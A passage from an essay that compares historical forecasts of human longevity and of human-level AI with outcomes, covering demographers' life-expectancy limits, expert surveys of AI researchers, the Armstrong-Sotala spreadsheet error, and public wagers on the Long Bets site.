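Oeppen and Vaupel also looked up, for each year since 1840, the country where women lived longest. The record rose in an almost perfectly straight line, by nearly three months a year, from about 45 years in Sweden in 1840 to almost 85 in Japan in 2000. Extending that line would have produced better forecasts than the experts made.

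These ceilings had conditions too. Dublin assumed no radical innovations, and Olshansky and colleagues assumed no major breakthrough against ageing itself. No such breakthrough had arrived by 1996, yet life expectancy at age 50 had already exceeded the limit Olshansky and colleagues set in 1990, so that forecast was clearly wrong. Their better-known limit, a life expectancy at birth of 85 years for men and women combined, has lasted longer. Hong Kong has passed it, but Japan has not.

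In 2021 Vaupel and two colleagues reviewed the evidence again in *Demographic perspectives on the rise of longevity*. They concluded that record life expectancy was still rising by almost 2.5 years per decade, and that most children born since 2000 would reach 100 if this continued. They also warned that lifespans might rise very little, or much faster than before.

Olshansky and colleagues answered in 2024 with *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century*. They studied eight of the longest-lived countries, plus Hong Kong and the United States, from 1990 to 2019, and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. Unless medicine can markedly slow ageing, they wrote, no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100. This directly contradicts Vaupel's projection, but nobody can check either forecast until the next century.

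Data through 2019 allow a partial check. Japanese women's life expectancy was 84.6 years in 2000, and Oeppen and Vaupel's line implied a record of about 89.2 by 2019. Japanese women reached 87.5 that year and women in Hong Kong about 88. The line was a year or two too high, a small error compared with those of the old ceilings. But Japanese women's gains slowed to about 1.5 years per decade, as Olshansky would expect.

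Research since then has mostly supported a slowdown. In 2025 José Andrade and colleagues forecast the lifespans of people born in 23 rich countries. Average lifespan rose by about five and a half months with each birth year from 1900 to 1938, but they expect it to rise by only two and a half to three and a half months with each birth year from 1939 to 2000. More than half of the slowdown comes from deaths before the age of five, which were already so rare that they could not fall much further. Future gains have to come from keeping old people alive, which is harder.

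De Grey expected a breakthrough too soon, and several demographers were too cautious about a trend. The demographers' error was easier to avoid, because they predicted against a long series of measurements, while de Grey had no such series for the rejuvenation of mice. These errors do not show that either side would have done better on the other's question. Olshansky, who co-wrote papers with de Grey, said escape velocity was not close, and so far he has been right.

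### Actuaries, and experts who give no dates

In 1999 the futurism section of the Society of Actuaries ran a two-round Delphi survey of its members, who predict deaths for a living. The first round drew 115 responses. *Delphi Study 2000* (Wolzenski, 2013) compared the answers for 2010 with what happened.

| Question about the United States | Starting figure | Forecasts for 2010 | Actual in 2010 |
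|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 76.5 years (1997) | Mean of 79; 82% chose 77–79 | 78.7 years |
| Heart disease deaths per 100,000 | 271 (1995) | 26% expected fewer than 200 | 194 |
| Cancer deaths per 100,000 | 201 (1995) | 68% expected fewer than 200 | 186 |
| AIDS deaths per 100,000 | 13 (1995) | 2% expected fewer than 5 | 3 |

The actuaries' life expectancy forecast missed by only 0.3 years, but it almost exactly matched the past trend. Adding 0.2 years annually to 76.5 for 13 years gives 79.1, so their forecast was sensible but not clearly better than extending the trend. They did much worse on heart disease and AIDS, where death rates fell abruptly. Wolzenski noticed that they did best on modest changes and continuing trends, and worst when something changed substantially or reversed direction.

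For 2050, 96% of respondents expected a life expectancy of at least 80, which looked very safe in 2010. But American life expectancy was only about 79 in 2024, barely above its 2010 level. Extrapolating the old trend, which had worked well for the 13 years up to 2010, would have given 81.5.

Biologists who study ageing have been more reluctant to name dates. In 2005 de Grey said that many colleagues thought they should keep quiet until they knew more, and he called silence irresponsible. That year MIT Technology Review offered $20,000 to any molecular biologist who could show that his SENS plan was unworthy of learned debate. According to the biographical note published with de Grey's 2005 talk, the judges decided that his ideas did not convince many experts but were "not demonstrably wrong". They did not assess his timetable.

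Scientists' reluctance to set targets is understandable, since earlier targets have not been met. The LessWrong post cites the historian Ilia Stambler on researchers of the early 20th century, who typically hoped for lifespans of about 100 years in the short term and 150 to 200 in the long term. A century later, no country has an average lifespan of even 90. De Grey responds to this sort of argument in the 2006 paper by saying that every difficult technology fails until it first succeeds, so past failures reveal little about how close success is. That is a fair point, but it gives no reason to expect success in 25 years rather than 100.

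Like the silent readers of the Extropian list, gerontologists who name no dates cannot be scored. In the 2025 talk, de Grey said the field needed mouse results dramatic enough to give experts the courage to predict escape velocity within, say, ten years, because such predictions would persuade the public to demand action. Forecasts made for that purpose would be a poor guide to what the experts believed. Two years earlier, he had helped launch the Dublin Longevity Declaration, a statement for scientists to sign. He described it as harder-hitting than anything they had signed before, but it contained no time frames.

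## Expert surveys and collected statements on human-level AI

AI researchers have been more willing than gerontologists to name dates, at least when asked. Surveys of large groups of them have often given a very different impression of what the field believed than collections of public statements, which cover only the few who chose to announce their views.

### Michie's poll and the famous forecasts

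*Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973), a *Nature* article by the Edinburgh AI researcher Donald Michie, contains the earliest known survey. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI took part. One question was how many years it would be before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a LessWrong post, gives the counts for the 63 who answered it.

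| Answer | Date implied | Respondents | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1977 | 0 | – |
| 10 years | 1982 | 1 | At least 40 years too early |
| 20 years | 1992 | 16 | At least 30 years too early |
| 50 years | 2022 | 20 | Close, if today's systems count |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 26 | Right, unless the systems of 2022 count |

The median answer in the Michie survey was 50 years, and only 17 of the 63 answers were clearly far too early. The options were coarse, so someone who expected a wait of 35 years may have rounded up to 50. Michie said that such forecasts had no objective basis and that one could only collect "samples of subjective opinion". AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. Of the respondents who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible,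 and most of the others called it substantial.

The forecasts that people remember from this period are much bolder. Muehlhauser's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* traces many of them to their original sources. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be tackling the hardest problems in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years. Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

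Some of the other famous examples are unreliable. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach quoted Minsky in *Life* magazine as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and another researcher complained that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. But Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because in the same passage Simon expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service.

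Some experts were more cautious, but they had less reason to publish their views. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. Most early AI papers gave no dates for human-level AI. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described machines as "still remote" from the complexity of human thought, even though it studied which AI products might soon be possible.

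In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) compared Michie's poll of 63 people with the main collection of old AI forecasts, which contained only eleven other predictions from before 1980. Grace argued that if those eleven disagreed with the poll, they were the outliers. Early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism therefore rests on a few very prominent people.

### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

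That collection began as a project of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. Two researchers searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) then looked for patterns in the dates. Stuart Armstrong also organized the grading of Kurzweil's predictions.

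Few of the 95 statements gave a clear year with a 50% probability, so Armstrong had to convert the rest to single dates. He replaced a range with its midpoint and a survey with its median answer. If someone predicted only a partial AI or a superintelligent one, he used that date unchanged.

These rules affect the results. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* notes that someone who says "in about 100 years" and someone who says "within about 100 years" probably mean similar things, but taking midpoints can put their predictions 50 years apart. Counting a survey as one prediction also gave Michie's 63 respondents together the same weight as Good alone. The original dataset accidentally included Michie's poll twice, under different names, but the poll still made up only two of the 95 entries.

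Armstrong and Sotala expected the forecasts to be poor before they looked at the data. Research on expertise suggests that people become good judges when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right, as weather forecasters do. Human-level AI had never arrived, so forecasters could not learn from experience when to expect it. Armstrong and Sotala also argued that people can estimate fairly well how long steady work will take, but usually can't predict when they will reach a new insight, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

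They tested two popular theories about AI forecasters. One was the Maes-Garreau law, which holds that people predict a technology will arrive just before their own death, in time to save them. Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed it in 2007 and named it after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. If the law were true, a 40-year-old who expected to live to 80 would tend to predict AI in 40 years, and a 60-year-old who expected the same would tend to predict it in 20.

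Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of those predicted dates (22%) were within five years of the forecaster's estimated year of death. AI Impacts later tested the Maes-Garreau law on an edited version of the data by comparing forecasters' ages with how long they expected to wait for AI. The law implies that older forecasters should predict much shorter waits, but the correlation was −0.017, or practically zero. The hope of being rescued by AI does not explain the dates in the collection, though some individuals may well have that hope.

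The other theory was that forecasters always predict human-level AI in about twenty years, which is soon enough to interest people but late enough that the forecaster can retire before the prediction is tested. The data gave this some support. In the group that Armstrong and Sotala labelled experts, 21 of 62 predictions (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, which they called "weak evidence" for the theory. In the other group, 13 of 33 predictions (39%) fell in that range.

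They also found a similar pattern in 15 predictions that had already failed, and took this as a sign that newer forecasts suffered from the same biases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a forecast could fail by 2012 only if its date fell before then, so the failed group could hardly contain many long-range forecasts. A forecast of "twenty years" could also be badly wrong in 1965 but reasonable in 2010, when it would point to 2030.

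Their most quoted conclusion was that expert predictions were "indistinguishable" from those of non-experts. If that is right, expertise in AI made no visible difference to when people expected human-level AI, which would matter a great deal for comparing enthusiasts with professionals.

### The spreadsheet error

The conclusion rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, co-founder of AI Impacts, had worked closely with the data and could not find where Armstrong and Sotala had recorded who was an expert. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace 2016), she reconstructed what had probably happened.

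The public spreadsheet had no column for whether the forecaster was an expert. Eight columns covered how the forecaster had reached the prediction, such as by a causal model, a philosophical argument or "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to have included both experts who relied on their own intuition without giving further reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts said.

The "expert authority" label was on 62 predictions and missing from 33, the same as the numbers of experts and non-experts in the paper. Sotala said that someone must have read the column as a list of experts, and he and Armstrong agreed that the finding rested on this error.

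Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter, both AI researchers, counted as non-experts because they gave detailed arguments. Brad Darrach, the journalist who wrote the *Life* article that Minsky denounced, counted as an expert because he quoted researchers. Good, Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks were each in both groups because they had made several predictions and explained only some of them.

Grace thought the label still matched real expertise fairly well, with only about ten of the 95 entries obviously doubtful and another 30 doubtful for other reasons. But that is too many errors for a comparison meant to show that the groups looked alike. The mistake leaves open whether experts and non-experts differed, because Armstrong and Sotala had not tested it. Neither their result on the Maes-Garreau law nor the peak at around twenty years across the whole collection depended on the column.

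People still quote the original claim, partly because it remains in the paper's abstract. It also remains in *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong's LessWrong post about the same data, which describes the 33 as "journalists, writers and such".

### Sorting the forecasters again

AI Impacts cut the collection to 65 predictions by removing duplicates, surveys and some entries that were not really about human-level AI. It then sorted the forecasters by what they worked on. The table also includes Armstrong's replacement analysis, which Grace published with the correction. His percentages seem to include forecasts from before 2000, so they cover more people than the first two columns of figures.

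| Group | Forecasts since 2000 | Median date | 10–25 years ahead | Over 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The groups' forecasts no longer look alike when the forecasters are sorted this way. People working directly on AGI gave dates about as early as the futurists did, and 18 years earlier than other AI researchers did.

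The dates are approximate. For each statement, AI Impacts recorded the year by which the forecaster seemed to think AI more likely than not. It would record 2060 for someone who privately expected AI in 2020 but was asked only about 2060.

It is also unclear whether the collection represents any wider group. Muehlhauser found that 18 of the 65 predictions came from a close circle of futurists who had met through mailing lists such as the Extropians' and its offshoots. Another 23 came from a series of interviews that Alexander Kruel, a transhumanist blogger, conducted in 2011 and 2012, and most of those appeared on LessWrong, a site that MIRI had created. Five came from the earliest AI scientists. This supposed history of expert opinion on AI therefore largely reflects whom one enthusiast community knew and interviewed. Muehlhauser suggests that people from the machine-learning conferences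 might have found a fairly different set if they had done the searching.

### Did the optimists know more?

Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offers three explanations for why AGI researchers expect human-level AI sooner than other AI researchers do. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, as people generally do. They may have joined the subfield because they were already optimistic. Or they may know more about what is coming because they are closer to the work.

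Selection alone can produce a large gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other people. Suppose that 100 students with the same information each guess a different year for human-level AI, from 2021 to 2120, and only the 30 who guess 2050 or earlier go into AGI research. The median date is then about 2035 among the AGI researchers and about 2085 among the others. Grace found it hard to imagine that selection had no effect.

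The shape of the data does not clearly favor any of the three explanations. If AGI researchers underestimate their own project, their predicted waits might all be shorter by the same proportion. If they selected themselves, their dates should look like the early part of the other researchers' dates. If they know more, their dates might cluster in a narrower band. Grace found that all three patterns would look much the same on a graph and would roughly fit the data, which is not surprising with 13 people in one group and 16 in the other.

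A later survey found a similar gap with a cleaner method, because everyone answered the same questions. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, one of them specifically about human-level AI. Attendees of that conference gave earlier dates than those at the two general ones. This makes the gap more likely to be real but doesn't explain it, because people choose which conferences to attend.

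The American public fits the selection story badly, since that story implies that people farther from AI research should expect AI later. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, based on a 2018 survey of American adults, found that the median respondent gave a 54% chance of such AI by 2028, decades earlier than researchers expected it. Different definitions might explain the gap, but GovAI doubted this because a pilot survey with a definition closer to the researchers' gave similar results. Perhaps many respondents had little idea and answered near 50%. Still, the six "others" in the AI Impacts data, whose median was 2101, clearly do not represent ordinary people. They cared enough about AI to make a public statement about it, and some of them probably did so because they thought the enthusiasts were wrong.

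Progress since 2015 has made the AGI researchers' median of 2033 look much more plausible than it did then. This is some evidence that they knew more, but it is not decisive. Any group that selected itself for expecting AI early will look wise if AI comes early, whether or not its members had good reasons. To distinguish knowledge from self-selection, one would have to check whether the researchers also foresaw how AI would advance.

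### Asking thousands of researchers

A survey can avoid some of these problems by approaching everyone in a defined group. Most early surveys after Michie's did not do this well. Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, notes that many of them questioned groups made up mostly of people who weren't AI scientists, or mostly of human-level AI researchers and enthusiasts.

In 2016 Grace and others began a series of surveys of people who had recently published at leading machine-learning conferences. The table shows the years by which the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines outdoing people at every task and in every occupation, with Michie's median for comparison.

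| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 63 | 2022 | – |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, who had worked with Grace on the 2016 survey, joined others in surveying machine-learning researchers in late 2019, before the second survey in the series. The answer, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress*, was nearly the same, with the combined forecast giving a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060.

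For the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues emailed about 18,500 working addresses and got answers from 15% of them. They kept the invitation vague to avoid mainly attracting people with strong views about AI's future, and they paid respondents $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Most respondents saw only some of the questions; 1,714 were asked the task question and 774 the occupation question.

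Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three probabilities, showing how likely that person thought the milestone was by each year, and then averaged the curves. Such an average can hide deep disagreement. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 10% chance of machines doing every task by 2027, which could mean that everyone thought it 10% likely, or that one respondent in ten was certain it would happen and the rest were certain it would not. The individual answers did vary widely.

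The wording of the question matters at least as much as who answers it. The gap between the task and occupation forecasts was about 70 years in 2023 and exceeded 60 years in all three surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know why, but only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation question also came after others about specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and thinking through those examples may have made full automation seem harder.

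Grace and colleagues also estimated the date less directly, by asking researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own subfield had covered since they joined it. If a subfield has covered a third of the distance in ten years, it should need another twenty at the same pace. The median result was 19 years, or about 2042. So one could cite the same survey to report that AI researchers in 2023 expected human-level AI in 2042, 2047 or 2116.

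The shift between 2022 and 2023 is better supported than any single forecast date. The forecast for every task moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years in 14 months. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the original two gave answers very similar to everyone else's. The shift also does not depend on question format, since even the format that produces later dates put the 50% point 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

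ChatGPT's release between the two surveys probably explains much of the change. But researchers could have seen most of the underlying progress earlier. OpenAI published GPT-3, a direct ancestor of ChatGPT, in 2020, yet the 2022 forecast was almost the same as the 2016 one. This suggests that many researchers were not following progress toward human-level AI very closely, which is understandable, since most of them worked on narrower problems.

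The forecasts are also somewhat inconsistent with each other. For the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the expected dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. Grace and colleagues compared the forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2016 and found that 15 had moved later. Yet the expected date for machines doing *every* task had moved 14 years earlier since 2016. Machines cannot do every task until they can do the hardest one, so respondents seem to have answered the question about every task from a general impression rather than from their forecasts for individual tasks.

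### Scoring the near-term forecasts

Nobody can score the main forecast yet, but many of the 2016 predictions about specific tasks had dates close enough to check. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) compared the median predictions with what AI had publicly achieved by early 2023. By his count, the experts had expected nine milestones by then, and ten had happened.

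The experts' predictions had a Brier score of 0.21. Levermore then checked whether the experts had generally predicted events too early or too late. Their score would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or to happen sooner by the same factor (0.29), so there was no sign of a strong bias in either direction.

A score of 0.21 is only a little better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. If the score covers all 32 narrow tasks in the survey, someone who gave every task a 30% chance would have scored (10 × 0.7² + 22 × 0.3²) ÷ 32, or about 0.215. Choosing 30% would have required a good sense of the overall pace of progress, but no idea which tasks were easier. The experts judged the overall pace well, but it is much less clear that they knew which milestones would come first.

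Levermore warns that his judgments about which milestones had been met were somewhat subjective, and that success on near-term questions may be weak evidence of success on long-term ones. He also used the experts' stated probabilities without estimating values for the years in between, which often meant rounding down. After a reader disputed several of his judgments, he changed his mind on two milestones, one about the video game StarCraft and one about programs that explain their moves in games, which raised the score from 0.19 to 0.21. Timing also affected the result. A comment on Levermore's post points out that part of what the experts got right was ChatGPT, which had come out only about three months before he published.

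### Early and late milestones as of 2026

Progress since 2023 has made some of the forecasts look far too cautious. The table lists tasks from the 2016 and 2023 surveys for which the forecasts are fairly easy to compare with what happened. These tasks are not a random sample.

| Task | Survey | 50% date | Position in December 2026 | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2016 | 2026 | Met by 2023 | About −3 years |
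| Fold laundry as well as a shop worker | 2016 | About 2022 | Robots were still slower in 2025 | At least 3 years |
| Do a truck driver's job | 2016 | 2027 | Driverless trucks on some routes | None possible yet |
| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Probably met | Slightly negative, if met |
| Wire a new house | 2023 | 2040 | Not met | None possible yet |
| Write a high-quality machine-learning paper | 2023 | 2042 | Depends on how much human help counts | Unclear |
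| Prove theorems fit for top mathematics journals | 2023 | 2045 | Met by 2026 | −19 years or more |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Met in 2026 | −24 years |

The largest errors are in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers' median forecast for solving a famous open problem was 27 years, the longest for any task on the list, but it took three. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow, which thousands of AI agents had found in 88 hours. A median of 27 years allows some chance of a much earlier date, so this does not prove that the forecast was unreasonable. But the researchers also put publishable theorems 22 years away, which was far too late, so these credentialed experts were much too pessimistic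 about their own technology.

They did worse in the other direction on laundry, and AI still seems some way from being able to wire a house. Michie had recognized the difficulty of physical tasks in 1973, when he wrote that sending a robot to the tobacconist and back would be much harder than guiding a spacecraft to the Moon, because the stairs might be blocked or the door locked. He argued that people find such errands easy only because they have practiced for most of their waking lives.

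Armstrong and Sotala had used the Riemann hypothesis as their example of an insight whose timing nobody could sensibly predict. An AI-assisted proof settled it in November 2026. The 2047 forecast remains open, because Grace and colleagues asked about every task that human workers do, including jobs such as wiring a house.

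## Long Bets and other public wagers

A public bet puts money and a reputation behind a forecast, and it needs a second person who disagrees. By contrast, AI researchers who predict in a survey that machines will do every task by 2047 lose nothing if they are wrong. In 2002 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* and Stewart Brand, who founded an early online community called the WELL, started a registry of public bets called Long Bets. Baer, Baker and colleagues (2002) introduced the project and its first bets in *Wanna Bet?*, and hoped the project would eventually show what kinds of people are most reliably right about the future.

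Under Long Bets' published rules, a predictor pays $50 to post a forecast that looks at least two years ahead, under their real name and with a written argument. The forecast becomes a bet if a challenger writes a counterargument and the two agree on a stake of at least $200 each (the minimum was $1,000 at launch). The Long Now Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes long-term thinking, invests the money and keeps half of any growth. The rest goes to a charity the winner chose. If the bettors disagree about who won, or one of them has died, the foundation decides.

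The odds are always even, so a bet shows only whether each person puts the probability above or below 50%. A predictor who is 55% sure makes the same bet as one who is 99% sure. A bet may not show even that if the bettor doesn't care much about the stake, since someone who wants publicity for an idea might risk $200 on a forecast they think will probably fail.

### The bets decided so far

Long Bets has produced few results. The essayist Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, counted 29 bets by February 2017, nine of which had finished. The first to finish was about baseball, and the most famous, which the investor Warren Buffett won, was about hedge funds. No full count of the technology bets is available, but at least six have a clear outcome.

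| Forecast | Due | Did it happen? | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs outrank the *New York Times* site in Google searches on the top news stories | 2007 | Yes | Predictor |
| A profitable video-on-demand service offers 10,000 titles to 5 million subscribers | 2010 | Yes | Predictor |
| Two leading American newspapers call Russia the world leader in software | 2012 | No | Challenger |
| The Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, destroys the Earth | 2018 | No | Challenger |
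| The web address of the bet itself stops working | 2022 | No | Challenger |
| A mission to another star sets off | 2025 | No | Challenger, under the terms |

In all six bets, the predictor expected a change and the challenger doubted it. The predictors won two. Six coin tosses give two heads or fewer about a third of the time (22 in 64), so this is very weak evidence that people who predict change do worse than people who doubt them. The total also depends on what counts as technology. *Long Bets 02013 Update* (Long Now Foundation, 2013) reports a win for someone who predicted that Americans would drive fewer miles in 2010 than in 2005. Adding that bet makes the predictors' record three out of seven. Leaving out the collider bet, which the predictor could never have collected on, makes it two out of five.

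The table is even weaker evidence of how enthusiasts compare with experts, because most of the bettors were industry insiders. Esther Dyson, who bet on Russia, had invested in several Russian startups, and her challenger, Bill Campbell, chaired the software company Intuit.

The interstellar bet was between two enthusiasts. Centauri Dreams' *Betting on an Interstellar Future* (2008) describes Tibor Pacher, who made the prediction, as a physicist turned software consultant who promoted interstellar research. His challenger, Paul Gilster, writes the Centauri Dreams blog. Pacher predicted that an interstellar probe would launch within 17 years. Shuch's *The Bet Has Been Won!* gives the conditions, which included a journey of less than 2,000 years. To reach the nearest star in that time, a probe would have to average about 640 kilometres a second, more than 35 times the speed of Voyager 1. Shuch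 argued, not very seriously, that Pacher had already won because people had beamed radio messages at other stars. The deadline passed in December 2025, and Payload reports that a startup's founders now hope to launch the first mission to Alpha Centauri by 2029.

### Predictions that nobody challenged

Most forecasts on the site never became bets. Gwern found about 207 open predictions in 2017, and judged that among those that had expired, more than three times as many had proved false as true. These predictions are a larger sample than the decided bets and probably closer to what enthusiasts believed, since anyone with $50 could post one. But they mix technology with politics and religion, and several came from people who thought they had disproved modern physics. One entry from 2008, "Immortal Mice by 2015", was even bolder than Aubrey de Grey's forecast for mice at the time.

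The foundation reviewed some of the unchallenged predictions for 2020 in *12 Long Bets and Predictions about 02020* (Long Now Foundation, 2020). Two of the six about technology came true, both about solar and wind power. In 2004 Jigar Shah predicted that renewable sources would supply 75% of new American generating capacity in 2020, and the official projection in January 2020 was 76%. In 2013 Ramez Naam predicted that new solar or wind power would be cheaper than new coal or gas across at least a quarter of the continental United States. Shah and Naam could both extend a measured trend, as Farmer and Lafond did for solar modules.

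The predictions that failed had no such trend to support them. They included the teleportation of clothes and books, a Moon landing by a craft that expels no propellant, and a fusion reaction that yields more usable energy than it takes to ignite. The foundation graded a prediction of over-the-counter tickets to the Moon "yes and no" because a company had sold seats for short trips to the edge of space, though most graders would probably have said no.

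The timing error of even a precise-looking prediction can depend on how its terms are defined. *Long Bets in 02010* (Rose, 2009) lists a forecast that a company would sell a quantum computer with over 100 qubits, or access to one, by the end of 2010. D-Wave began selling a 128-qubit machine in May 2011, but it could handle only one narrow class of problems. IBM introduced a general-purpose processor of about that size in 2021. The forecast was therefore five months too early, or eleven years if the computer had to be general-purpose.

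### Doubling a donation

Gwern saw the weak predictions as a chance to raise more money for charity. For example, a donor with $500 for charity might find someone predicting that teleportation will exist in three years. If the donor bets the $500 against that prediction and wins, the charity gets about $1,000.

The gain is smaller than it looks because the money sits in a cautious fund. Gwern guessed that the fund grows by 3% a year at best, while shares grow by about 7%. If p is the chance of winning and t the number of years, the bet raises more for charity than investing the money and giving it later only if

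2 × p × 1.03ᵗ > 1.07ᵗ

For a two-year bet to be a better choice than buying shares, the donor must be at least 54% sure of winning. The figure rises to 73% for ten years and 99% for 18 years. Beyond that, buying shares is better even if the donor is certain to win. Long Bets therefore discourages the long-term bets it was set up to encourage, at least among people who want to maximize their donations.

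In practice, the main obstacle was that predictors would not bet. In spring 2017, Gwern offered to bet against four predictions for 2020, including one about teleportation. Another came from Adrian Bowyer, the engineer behind a 3D printer that makes many of its own parts, who had predicted in 2008 that self-replicating manufacturing machines would be commonplace. One of the four predictors began to negotiate, but Gwern reports that few or none of the offers led to a bet. The predictors may still have believed their forecasts when they made them, since Bowyer's had become clearly unlikely to come true only by 2017.

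Gwern concluded that the foundation should wind the project down. In a comment on a similar analysis, *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, the site's original programmer replied that people make Long Bets to state a view clearly and be held to it, and that nobody makes one to raise more money for charity. The site still attracts some such bets. Particle.news' *Avi Loeb Accepts Michael Shermer's $1,000 Long Bets Challenge on Alien Confirmation* describes a recent one about whether scientific bodies will confirm extraterrestrial life by the end of 2030.

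### Video on demand by 2010

The video bet is the clearest case of an expert losing by being too cautious. Gordon Bell had designed some of the most important computers of the 1960s and 1970s, and in 2002 he was a Microsoft researcher. His opponent, Jim Griffin, had run the technology department of a record company. *Long Bet* (Griffey, 2010) lists some of Bell's doubts: homes lacked enough bandwidth, video compression was not good enough, and he did not think five million people would want to watch films on a PC while checking their email.

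According to The Mary Sue's *Netflix Wins a Bet from 8 Years Ago* (2010), Bell also argued that because the necessary technology already existed and no service had appeared after so many years, none would appear within a decade. "Progress has been nil," he wrote. This "no change" baseline failed because Netflix, which had started out mailing DVDs, began streaming films in 2007. By late 2010 it expected to end the year with more than 19 million subscribers.

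Visitors to Long Bets can vote on each bet, and many more sided with Griffin than with Bell, a distinguished engineer. This is weak evidence that interested amateurs forecast better than Bell, because people could vote at any time, and those who voted in 2009 already knew about Netflix. A count of only the votes cast in 2002 would be much more informative.

Bell's opponents were not all confident, either. One commenter in June 2002 thought that a profitable video-on-demand business was a stretch "even by 2020".

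### Pilotless planes, plagues and collapse

In another early bet, Craig Mundie, then Microsoft's chief technology officer, predicted that passengers would routinely fly in pilotless planes by 2030. He expected computers to become about 4,000 times more powerful over 18 years, as they would by doubling in power every 18 months (2¹² = 4,096), and engineers to learn how to build machines that almost never fail. Eric Schmidt, a pilot who was then running Google, bet against him.

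They agreed that planes could already take off, cruise and land by themselves. Schmidt's argument was mainly about emergencies, air traffic control and the American aviation regulator, which he thought would need at least 50 years to approve such flights. So far he has been right about airlines, which still put pilots in the cockpit. But in 2025 Chinese regulators licensed two companies to carry paying passengers in small pilotless aircraft with multiple rotors. *Wired* printed the forecast with the words "commercial airline passengers", while the version on the site that Gwern quotes has only "commercial passengers". The omission of "airline" could affect the outcome of the bet if the small aircraft become common by 2030 and count as planes.

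A bet on biotechnology has a more serious problem, because its result depends on the disputed origin of COVID-19. The astronomer Martin Rees predicted that bioterror or "bioerror" would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017. COVID-19 killed far more than a million people, but scientists and intelligence agencies still dispute whether the pandemic began with a laboratory accident. Neither man is a biologist, and someone who judged the risk of an accident very well could still lose the bet.

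Kelly had already learned how much wording matters from a bet of his own. In 1995 he bet the writer Kirkpatrick Sale, a critic of technology, $1,000 that by 2020 the world would be "not even close" to a convergence of currency collapse, war between rich and poor, and environmental disaster. *Concluding our 25-year Bet* (Kelly, 2021) gives the verdict of their judge, the book editor William Patrick. Patrick ruled for Sale on the environment and for Kelly on the economy, and called the war between rich and poor a toss-up with an edge to Sale. Kelly won what Patrick called "a squeaker", and only because Sale needed all three disasters to converge. Kelly, who had expected an easy win, admitted that "close" was a poor word to bet on.

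### Kapor against Kurzweil

The first bet on the site is between the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor and Ray Kurzweil, the most prominent of the graded futurists. Kapor predicted that no computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil challenged him, so in this bet the challenger is the one who expects change. The total stake is $20,000.

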